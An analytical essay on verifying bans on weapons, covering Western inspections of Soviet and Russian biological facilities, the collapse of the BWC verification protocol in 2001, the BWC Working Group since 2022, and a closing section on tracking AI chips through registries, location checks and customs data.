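The reports were also secret, so other BWC members never received a common set of findings that they could judge or act on. A formal complaint to the Security Council would have been the obvious next step, but Kelly expected Russia to veto any inquiry.

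### Did the visits fail to detect violations, or fail to stop them?

Detection succeeded at the civilian sites, but it depended heavily on Pasechnik. The teams used his information to choose the first sites and to judge what they heard there. Foreign suppliers' records had played a similar role in Iraq, but the Soviet programme ran mostly on domestic resources, so it left no comparable trail of invoices. Without the defectors, the teams would probably have had much more trouble choosing institutes or challenging the explanations they were given.

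The teams could not establish whether Russia was still developing weapons at the military sites, where such work was most likely to continue. Kelly reports that Western experts came to disagree widely over whether the programme was active, dormant or no longer capable of restarting.

Evidence from Biopreparat justified a demand to see Russia's military laboratories, but the governments that made this demand could not enforce it. Better instruments or larger teams would have helped little, because Russia could still refuse to let inspectors in.

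The visits had some effect. Kelly credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission and with the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk also changed their use, though it is unclear how much the visits contributed. Russia's economic collapse gave both sites a strong reason to find civilian work anyway.

Funding later gave outsiders more access than the inspections had. American and European programmes paid former weapons institutes to convert to civilian research. Leitenberg writes that this let outsiders into the Biopreparat and agricultural facilities and assured them that the work there was legitimate. Smithson alone has visited 16 former Soviet weapons facilities. Kelly was less convinced in 2002, because such projects rarely revealed much about the past and many of the old directors were still in charge. The three main military laboratories also remained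 closed to outsiders under these programmes.

Russia's refusal of access is a good reason to stay suspicious, but it does not prove that its programme continued. Iraq shows that refusing access can be a poor guide to what a state has. Kelly compared the two countries and thought it only "remotely possible" that both had really ended their programmes. Iraq turned out to have largely done so. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and no direct evidence of military work on biological weapons after 1996.

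### The official positions today

The U.S. State Department (2025) states that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the BWC, and that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. It cites incomplete declarations, continued secrecy and costly renovation at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. None of this proves by itself that the programme is offensive, because a defensive laboratory also needs renovation and may keep secrets. The published finding does not include any stronger evidence the US government may hold. The two countries did not discuss the issue in 2024, and the United States imposed further sanctions that May.

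Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, Russia reversed Yeltsin's admission of Soviet violations and now maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In June, Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that declassified American documents showed Ukraine had violated the BWC, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). In September, Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov wanted new mechanisms under the convention to assess scientific advances and check research, but this does not amount to an offer to open the military laboratories.

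This autumn an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the United States warned Moscow that withholding details ran counter to its international health obligations. A laboratory death is not evidence of weapons work, but if the institute is a civilian one, it is the kind of site that Russia agreed in 1992 to open at any time. Ten years later, Kelly already considered that arrangement "effectively dead".

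## The draft BWC verification protocol and its collapse in 2001

While Britain and the United States were failing to get into Russia's military laboratories, a much larger group of governments was trying to add inspections to the BWC. They spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that BWC members could join. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks ended. Even the draft's supporters accepted that inspectors could not be sure of catching a violator. Governments disagreed about whether less conclusive evidence would still be useful, and how much a government should risk to get it.

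### From 21 measures to 343 pages

In 1991 the United States blocked talks on verification because it thought no international body could verify the ban. It agreed only to a study, called VEREX, by government experts. By 1993 the experts had assessed 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite pictures, interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the convention.

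The study settled little. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, an American supporter of the protocol, published *Allergic Reaction* in the summer of 2001, just before the US rejection. In it, she took it as established that useful measures existed. Kenneth Ward, in *The BWC Protocol* (2004), called the study's results "vague and inconclusive". Ward was deputy head of the US delegation from 1995 until February 2001, so he knew the talks firsthand but was also defending his own government.

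US policy changed under President Bill Clinton. His administration still doubted that anyone could verify the BWC, but it thought a protocol could deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994 a special conference of BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol.

The group's mandate combined several largely unrelated aims. Western governments wanted ways to check compliance and a better exchange of information. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms. Developing countries insisted on measures to carry out Article X, which provides for cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology. Because the group worked by consensus, any government could delay agreement on inspections until it got what it wanted on trade or definitions.

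Clinton told the UN in 1996 that he wanted the protocol finished by 1998, but the negotiations went on for 24 sessions. Delegates put disputed wording in square brackets, and by spring 2001 their draft had 343 pages and more than 1,000 brackets. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a 218-page compromise text without brackets. Chairmen had also used compromise texts to finish the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

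### How Tóth's compromise would have worked

Under Tóth's text, states would have sent declarations to a new international organisation, which would also have employed the inspectors. States would have had to declare the sites most useful to a violator, such as vaccine plants, certain biodefence facilities, and laboratories working with listed microbes and toxins, but not every site that could make a biological weapon. According to Rosenberg, the text exempted many defence facilities and most pharmaceutical plants, and required no confidential information.

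The organisation would then have chosen declared sites at random for "transparency visits". Random selection would have let inspectors visit a site without accusing anyone, and negotiators looked for a formula that would spread the visits among countries. Inspectors could also have made a "clarification visit" if a declaration raised questions, for example about whether a state had left out a site.

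During a visit, inspectors would study what a plant was capable of making, without necessarily learning what it was making at the time. They would judge whether its equipment suited its stated purpose and matched what outsiders knew about its products. UNSCOM's inspectors had reasoned this way at Al Hakam, but they had also been able to take samples and enter any room. Visitors under the protocol could take no samples and would see only what the host allowed. Other governments had wanted the stricter rules of managed access, under which a host that refuses access to an area is expected to help inspectors answer their question another way.

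A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation, the protocol's version of a challenge inspection. Investigators could examine a suspect facility, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease. The request would go to the Executive Council, a committee of member states, and investigators could enter a suspect facility only if a majority voted in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, on which negotiators had modelled much of the protocol, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. This rule makes it much harder for an accused state to escape inspection by persuading a few governments to abstain.

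Rosenberg thought that the power to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have forced the Soviet Union to bar inspectors openly, and that the attention might have slowed the later growth of its programme. This seems doubtful, because Moscow kept inspectors out of its military laboratories throughout the 1990s and faced only modest diplomatic consequences. The protocol would have made such a refusal more public, but it contained no means of forcing a nuclear power to admit inspectors.

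### What the trial visits tested

During the negotiations, governments tested the proposed procedures at real sites and reported the results to the Ad Hoc Group. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits, most of them by US allies. Half involved more than one country or included foreign observers. Every report concluded that visits not prompted by an accusation would strengthen the BWC and increase confidence in compliance, and that hosts could protect confidential information.

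The finding about confidentiality is fairly convincing, because a host knows its own secrets and can judge whether visitors came close to them. It also fits the Russian visit to Evans Medical, where the company cleared itself without giving the visitors full access.

The trials provide much weaker evidence that visits could detect a violation. A government that offers one of its own plants for a trial presumably has nothing to hide there. To measure detection, the organisers would have needed some hosts to conceal a mock weapons project from inspectors who did not know which hosts were doing so. Rosenberg mentions no trial of this kind. At Al Dawrah, where the host was hiding something, experienced inspectors had visited repeatedly and judged the plant legitimate.

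The United States gave the group no official reports of trials. Rosenberg did not think this explained American opposition, since negotiators could also draw on inspections in Iraq and on the many trials that governments, including that of the United States, had held for the chemical treaty. But without such reports, the United States had no published tests to support its conclusions about what visits could achieve.

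### Could inspectors have caught a violator?

Donald Mahley, the head of the US delegation, announced the rejection of the protocol in Geneva on 25 July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would not detect violations, would not deter them, and would expose American secrets. Critics often conflate these arguments. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the administration had spent months reviewing the text and found 37 problems with it. Mahley said the United States could not support the text even with changes.

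He began his case on detection by estimating that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities relevant to the BWC, and he added that the list kept changing. Chemical inspectors have an easier job. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of plants make them, and those plants need recognisable equipment. A state's failure to declare one is itself suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work, so a missing declaration would reveal little.

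Mahley complained that states would declare an almost random selection of their relevant facilities, and that inspectors would then visit a random selection of those. A hypothetical example shows how small the chances could become. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 of them and receives five visits a year. If a violator uses one facility picked at random, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year is

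200/10,000 × 5/200 = 0.05 per cent

At that rate inspectors would arrive about once every 2,000 years.

Rosenberg answered that states would declare the sites a violator would most like to use, so the selection would not be random. In the same example, a violator who used one of the 200 declared sites would face a 2.5 per cent chance of a visit each year, or about 22 per cent over ten years. That is far higher than Mahley suggested, but the inspectors would still have to notice something. If they had a one in five chance of becoming suspicious during a visit, the chance of exposure over ten years would be only about 5 per cent.

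The protocol's supporters therefore relied mainly on making violations harder to hide, rather than on catching anyone in the act. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's former deputy director for intelligence, who thought a violator would ideally hide its programme in a commercial plant, which gives it a reason to buy equipment and materials. If the state had to declare that plant, it would move the work to a secret site rather than risk a visit. There it would have no cover story, and any sign of activity could alert intelligence services or prompt a challenge investigation.

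Iraq and the Soviet Union had both wanted civilian cover, so MacEachin was right about what violators look for. It is less clear that visits would have made violators give up that cover. Al Hakam was a declared plant from May 1991, and Iraq chose to keep up the pretence through inspections rather than abandon it. But Iraq had already stopped producing agents there, so it risked less than a state with a running programme would.

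Ward raises a harder problem for MacEachin's argument. A few kilograms of agent, made with equipment that fits in a single room, could be enough for a devastating attack. A state might not even need a stockpile, since it could keep starter cultures and take over a legitimate plant when it decided to attack. A violator could easily move such a small programme out of a declared site. The protocol would have been more of an obstacle to a state that wanted weapons on the Soviet scale.

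### Would visits have deterred anyone?

Mahley expected most visits to go to the countries he considered least likely to build biological weapons, because those countries have large biotechnology industries and therefore the most sites to declare. A formula to spread the visits more evenly would only partly correct this. He concluded that the system would not come close to deterring a violator.

John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, went further at a BWC review conference in November 2001. He argued that violators would sign the protocol, leave their secret sites out of their declarations and gain a "safe harbor" because the protocol would appear to certify their good behaviour. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that no state could be expected, under any treaty, to declare a programme the BWC already forbids.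 Bolton's objection would also apply to the BWC itself, which the United States supported.

Pearson and his co-authors, British academics who had followed the negotiations closely, also doubted that violators would join the protocol, since membership would increase their risk of exposure. This answers the charge that the protocol would give violators a safe harbour, but it also means that they could avoid visits by staying out. Refusal to join would have been only weak evidence against a state, and weaker still once the United States had also refused.

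Their better argument was that the protocol would add to other measures. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, August 2001) described a "web of deterrence" made up of treaties, controls on dangerous microbes, defences against attack and a firm response to violations. No part would stop a determined state on its own, but together they might persuade it that biological weapons were not worth the trouble. The protocol would also have required governments to make biological weapons work a crime and to set up national authorities, which could have hindered terrorists as well as states.

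This is a reasonable case for a modest benefit, but nobody could say how large, because the deterrent effect of a visit depends on how likely violators think they are to be exposed, and the negotiators had no way to measure that. Supporters also tended to assume that governments would act on their suspicions. The United States had often accused other states of violating the BWC, but Pearson and colleagues pointed out that it had never called the formal consultative meeting that the treaty already allowed. Cuba had used that procedure in 1997 to raise allegations against the United States.

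### Biodefence and commercial secrets

The United States told the group that it had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, and Mahley argued that it therefore had the most to lose. Declaring all biodefence work would reveal what a state could and could not defend against, but if states could leave some of it out, a violator could hide weapons work in undeclared facilities. Mahley thought Tóth's text would expose too much American work and still leave room for others to cheat.

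He also worried about companies. The capacity of a production line can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal how the owner keeps costs down. A company could cover things up, but it would never know what an experienced visitor had inferred from what was still visible. Doing so might also look suspicious and lead to false accusations that the company could refute only by revealing more.

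Rosenberg replied that American companies were already subject to far more intrusive inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration routinely inspects drug plants, as do countries that import American medicines. The chemical weapons treaty, which the United States had joined in 1997, covers toxins and many pharmaceutical plants and allows challenge inspections anywhere. Under Tóth's text, by contrast, visitors could not take samples and the host controlled their access.

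These comparisons weaken the commercial argument but do not eliminate it, because a company trusts its own regulator more than an inspection team that may include people from a competitor's country. Still, companies in Europe, some of them branches of the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol.

Mahley had been much more optimistic ten months earlier. Rosenberg quotes his September 2000 testimony to Congress, in which he said that chemical inspections had shown companies could protect their secrets. He was confident that negotiators could achieve equal protection in biology, and expected the effect on American facilities to be "manageable". In July 2001 he presented the US objections as long-standing. Both statements can be partly true, since the US government had been divided for years, but the risk to companies had not obviously grown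 in the meantime.

Industry opposition probably did more to shape the protocol than to cause its collapse. The visits to Pfizer in 1994 had turned much of the American drug industry against inspections, and many of the limits on access in Tóth's text met the industry's demands. By 2001, according to Rosenberg, the industry's organisations were keeping quiet and had taken no position on the text. She accused US officials of encouraging companies to complain and then using the complaints to hide their own policy concerns.

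Some of those concerns may have involved secret biodefence projects. In early September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's statement, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The Pentagon was also planning to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. The government described this work as defensive. Whether such work is legal under the BWC depends on its purpose, and an inspector who found a bomb and a hidden fermenter in another country would have been very reluctant to accept that they were for defence.

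The projects gave the administration an obvious reason to avoid declarations and visits, although no published evidence shows how much they influenced its decision. The Nevada plant also supports Mahley's argument about detection, because the Pentagon built this germ factory from ordinary equipment without attracting attention, and another government could do the same.

### "Cannot be verified" and "not worth the price"

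Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give "useful, accurate, or complete information". If this was true, no protocol could work and there was nothing to negotiate. He also said that the draft's usefulness did not outweigh its risks. This second claim, by contrast, is a judgement about trade-offs, so another government could reasonably disagree, or better terms could change the conclusion.

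Whether the BWC can be verified depends on what counts as verification. According to Rosenberg, the US government considered a treaty verifiable only if it could detect a violation with high confidence before the violation became a military threat. A few kilograms of agent can be a military threat, so the BWC fails this test almost by definition, as Rosenberg agreed. Mahley had also accepted this in 2000, when he told Congress that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the BWC effectively verifiable. It had wanted more openness about dual-use facilities, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

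Iraq shows that inspections can produce very useful information even when it is incomplete. Inspectors there never achieved a complete account, but they learned that Iraq had lied about 39 tonnes of growth media. They had vastly greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, but Mahley's claim was still too strong, because it was about the most intrusive inspections possible.

His judgement about the protocol's burdens is harder to dismiss. They would have fallen heavily on the United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry, while everyone would have shared the benefits. US allies had less to expose, so both sides could assess the visits in the same way and still reach different decisions.

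The negotiators' attempts to make the protocol less burdensome also made it less effective. Rosenberg lists changes that the United States demanded, including exemptions for biodefence facilities, a ban on sampling during visits and host control over access. The United States also changed the stated purpose of the random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". Each change protected a violator's facilities as well as American ones. Mahley conceded that some conditions the United States needed for ratification could in theory allow abuse, though he thought other countries would notice.

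Rosenberg considered it disingenuous of the United States to weaken the text and then reject it as weak. But a government can consistently believe that strong inspections are too burdensome and weak ones achieve too little. Still, if the United States had already concluded that no level of access would be acceptable, its allies spent years making concessions that could not have won its support.

### Would the talks have failed anyway?

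Ward argues that the talks were heading for failure whatever Washington did. He lists demands that other governments were still making in spring 2001, after they had seen Tóth's compromise.

| Who | Demand | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Definitions of key terms and threshold quantities of agents | Small stocks would be presumed lawful |
| Russia and China | No investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks | Inspectors could not investigate another Sverdlovsk |
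| China, India, Iran and Pakistan | Compulsory consultations before an investigation | The accused state would gain time to clean up |
| Pakistan | A right to refuse investigations on national security grounds | Any state could block an investigation of itself |
| China, Iran and others | Binding international rules on exports | Suppliers would lose discretion to refuse sales |

Russia's demand for thresholds would have been especially damaging, because a violator could have kept a lawful amount of bacteria and grown more when needed. When Russia asked for definitions of terms like "biological weapon" in 1995, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia had also proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation. A later proposal would have barred evidence from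 defectors, like the information Vladimir Pasechnik brought to Britain in 1989.

Ward infers that Russia was protecting an illegal programme. Russia's proposals would have helped it protect such a programme, but they do not prove that it had one. He admits that the motives of China and Iran were less clear.

The dispute over exports was just as difficult. Western governments coordinate their controls on sensitive biological equipment through the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to replace its members' national controls with common rules. A supplying country would have had to license a sale if the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully, and a panel of experts could have overruled a refusal. To defend its refusal, the supplying country would have had to show that the buyer had a weapons programme, perhaps by revealing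 secret intelligence. The four countries thought the existing controls let rich states decide who could develop a modern biotechnology industry.

Developing countries also wanted more help with laboratories, training and disease control. In 1999 they proposed that inspectors make fewer random visits whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number, so enough requests would have eliminated random visits.

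Tóth's text avoided most of these demands. Its article on exports contained only guidelines that each state could decide how to apply, so Rosenberg called the American objection on this point a red herring. But the lack of binding rules angered the governments that wanted them. Iran said there would be no protocol without a solution on transfers. On 4 May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and other states called for a return to the old bracketed draft, and Ward concluded that the compromise was dead.

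Events in July do not fit that conclusion well. Pearson and colleagues (2001) report that by the time Mahley spoke, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. In May, nine states had jointly repeated their demand for binding export rules. If the July count is right, most of those nine must have supported the text two months later. Whitehair and Brugger also cite an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the protocol.

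However, countries could support the text as a basis for a decision without accepting it, and they risked little by doing so because newspapers had been predicting an American rejection since April. Rosenberg also thought that China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan were using Washington's silence as a shield. They could have returned to their demands as soon as the United States accepted the text. Ward shows that success was far from certain, but he overstates the case by calling failure inevitable, since similar last-minute objections had not prevented agreement on the chemical weapons treaty.

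Divisions among Western governments had also weakened their position. The European Union wanted a protocol modelled closely on the chemical treaty, with broad declarations and a large organisation. Many US officials wanted only limited declarations and strong challenge investigations, but others in the government disagreed until 2000. Ward and Rosenberg draw opposite conclusions about the protocol, but both say that these divisions kept the United States from leading and the West from negotiating as a bloc.

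No one can know what another president would have done. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

Pearson and colleagues urged the other states to finish the protocol without the United States, but most were unwilling to continue. The delegations spent the rest of the session trying to write a report on their work, and failed because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States. In November the Bush administration proposed alternatives such as national criminal laws, a code of ethics for scientists and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. These would have exposed far less American work than regular visits, but would also have provided much less information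 about other countries' facilities.

### A second attempt since 2022

Verification returned to the BWC's formal agenda in 2022, when a review conference created the Working Group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers seven topics, including compliance, transparency, scientific advances and help for developing countries. The group originally planned to spend only 10 of its 60 meeting days on compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

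The group has made more progress on two proposed bodies that would not inspect anyone. One would advise BWC members on scientific developments, and the other would help them cooperate on peaceful biology. In December 2024 the group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, proposed a special conference to set them up in 2025. Russia blocked the plan the evening before the session closed, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), one of a series of reports by the British analyst Richard Guthrie. Russia argued that the group first had to finish every topic in its mandate. Meyer told delegates that if they waited, the new bodies would be "born old". The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference called Russia's argument a misreading.

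That same month the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said Russia had its own proposals for an effective verification mechanism and for investigating alleged violations. Russia can favour verification in principle and still block a particular package, as the United States did in 2001.

A year later, the group had agreed on only about half of its draft report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) blames much of the repetition on Iran, which kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported. Days later, Russia objected for the third year running to how observers could take part in the annual meeting of BWC members. The meeting opened and closed on the same day without discussing substantive issues, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

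In September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised BWC members to use the political opening rather than concentrate on the details of the proposal. American officials discussed the idea at an event in Geneva that December but left many questions unresolved. Such a system could help analysts compare declarations with trade records or scientific papers, but would not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

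By February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create a further working group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted verification to cover the whole treaty, including, for some, Article X's promise of peaceful cooperation. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also describes a split over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some delegations thought voluntary measures could be a useful addition, while others thought verification would be ineffective without legal obligations.

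Progress was quicker in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all the remaining points about what verification talks might cover. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections to the package in recent sessions, but the United States was also isolated on some points. It opposed letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation, and it alone opposed wording on balanced representation among scientific experts.

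The figure of 93.5 per cent overstates how close the group was to success. Export restrictions, one of the issues that had divided the Ad Hoc Group, were still partly unresolved. Delegates had also accepted individual paragraphs only on condition that they would agree on the whole report, so a single government could still undo all of that agreement. On verification, even a fully agreed report would only set up another group to discuss the subject.

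The consensus rule has let several governments stop progress for different reasons. Guthrie notes that without the rule, the Ad Hoc Group could have continued after the American rejection in 2001. BWC rules allow votes, but members have avoided them because each fears losing one later. A vote also could not make a reluctant state open its laboratories.

The Working Group began its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. The Italian ambassador had warned in August that without an agreement, the process risked "imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021.

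## Tracking AI chips as inspectors tracked growth media

UNSCOM disproved Iraq's cover story by comparing the growth media Iraq had bought with what its hospitals could have used, and it got its best figures from sellers abroad. Researchers now propose similar accounting for AI chips, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and very few factories can make them. In some ways chips are easier to track than growth media, since each can carry a serial number and none gets used up. But in December 2026 the head of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, admitted that its chips had reached China despite US export controls, so sellers' records are already incomplete.

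### From the factory to the data centre

To account for AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies mainly on sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors for the previous few years. National authorities would use these records to trace who bought the chips, and international inspectors could check samples of the records.

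*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry in which each new chip would get an entry when the factory makes it. The entry would list the chip's serial number, owner, location and declared use, and the owner would have to report every transfer.

Inspectors would then compare the registry with what is in the buildings. They would not have to count everything. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about

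1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The same formula applies to repeated visits to Iraqi plants, but it works better here because inspectors pick the chips at random, which makes the misses independent. An owner could still move chips from one building to another between visits, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and perimeter controls where that is a worry. A count also covers only the chips on the registry, so it can't detect any that were never registered.

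Chips could also report their location between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Servers in several places narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

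The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a capable state with physical access to them.

Nvidia already has a commercial version, called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers show US auditors the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. Such a tool should help against a dishonest reseller, but cheating would be much harder to detect if a government controlled the building and employed its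 own chip engineers.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how ready they are. Together with Scher and Thiergart's estimates, the ratings show that the simplest methods are the closest to ready.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now (Ansari) | False or missing paperwork |
| Physical counts | Usable now (Ansari) | Needs access and many inspectors |
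| Registry | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips sold before it starts |
| Location checks by software | Some engineering, no new research (Ansari) | Theft of the secret key |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant chips | At least two years (Scher and Thiergart) | No secure design yet, and slow replacement of old chips |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection (Ansari) | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |

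Scher and Thiergart made their estimate of at least two years in November 2024. In April 2026, Ansari still thought tamper-resistant location checks needed research and development, so it isn't clear that these checks are much closer to being ready.

### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose that a registry covers one million chips and inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of them. Each missing chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. If someone runs all 10,000 together for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, the total is

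10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier AI. It is also thirty times the 10^24 threshold above which Scher and co-authors proposed in 2025 that training be banned internationally.

The missing chips could also have trained some well-known models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The Llama figure comes from Meta, and the other two are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The missing chips could match the training compute of GPT-4 in about two months and that of GPT-5 in a little over six. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the largest training runs today may well be bigger.

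The same sum can be turned round to ask how many of these chips a violator would need.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of one million | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.03% | 80 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.3% | 800 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 8,000 |

By March 2003 inspectors could account for Iraq's growth media to within a few per cent. If they accounted for AI chips equally well, the missing chips could still be enough for a training run close to or above the highest of these thresholds. To verify the lowest threshold, inspectors would have to trace all but a few hundred chips in every million, which seems unrealistic for goods that thousands of companies buy, sell and throw away.

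Newer chips make the problem worse because the total number of operations rises in proportion to chip speed. If the missing chips were two and a half times as fast, 10,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. At five times the speed, they would perform 1.6 × 10^26, which exceeds every threshold in the table. A registry should therefore track total computing capacity as well as the number of chips, since the newest 1 per cent of chips could provide much more than 1 per cent of the capacity.

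These totals are upper limits. They assume that one party holds all the missing chips, has somewhere to run them and keeps them working together. In practice, some would be unreported breakages or typing errors, and the rest might belong to a hundred different owners. Before the Iraq war, officials treated an estimate of the anthrax Iraq could have made as evidence of anthrax it had, and an estimate of what missing chips could compute could be misused in the same way. A cheap precaution is to have someone witness the scrapping of old chips, because undocumented losses can prolong a dispute for years, as Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons did.

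Governments cannot calculate how small the gap has to be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Daley expects the same argument over the size of an undeclared training run.

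### Where chips are easier to trace than growth media

Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes drew on more than 200 foreign suppliers. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart say fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. A state cannot easily build one in secret, because it would need extremely specialised machines to print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think tracking those machines would probably prevent covert production for years.

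Chips are also easier to account for than growth media. UNSCOM could never fully account for Iraq's growth media, because bacteria consume it and Iraq had no trustworthy records of consumption. A chip is still in its rack after a year of use, and an inspector can read its serial number. Iraq could claim that thieves had taken 705 kg of peptone. A chip owner could also claim theft, but if the missing chips turned up elsewhere, inspectors could use the serial numbers to expose a false claim.

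The same durability makes every uncounted chip more dangerous. A tonne of growth media yields a limited amount of bacteria and expires within about five years. The 10,000 chips in the example can perform another 3 × 10^25 operations every 90 days for as long as they work, or about 5 × 10^26 in four years.

Outside records can still expose a discrepancy, as they did in Iraq. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

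This mismatch in customs records is the closest parallel so far to the 39 tonnes of growth media, but it is weaker evidence. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, for example because one country lists where goods were made and the other lists where the shipper said they were going. Some servers also contain no AI chips. The analyst has only this one mismatch, though it is large, whereas Iraq's explanation for the growth media failed four separate tests.

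China's figures were also unusually useful because American export controls do not bind Chinese customs officers, so they had little reason to leave out the servers. They would have a reason if China had signed a treaty limiting its own chips.

### What the smuggling cases show about sellers' records

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. After banned B300 chips turned up in the network of a state-owned Chinese company, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time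 he publicly acknowledged that the chips had gone to China.

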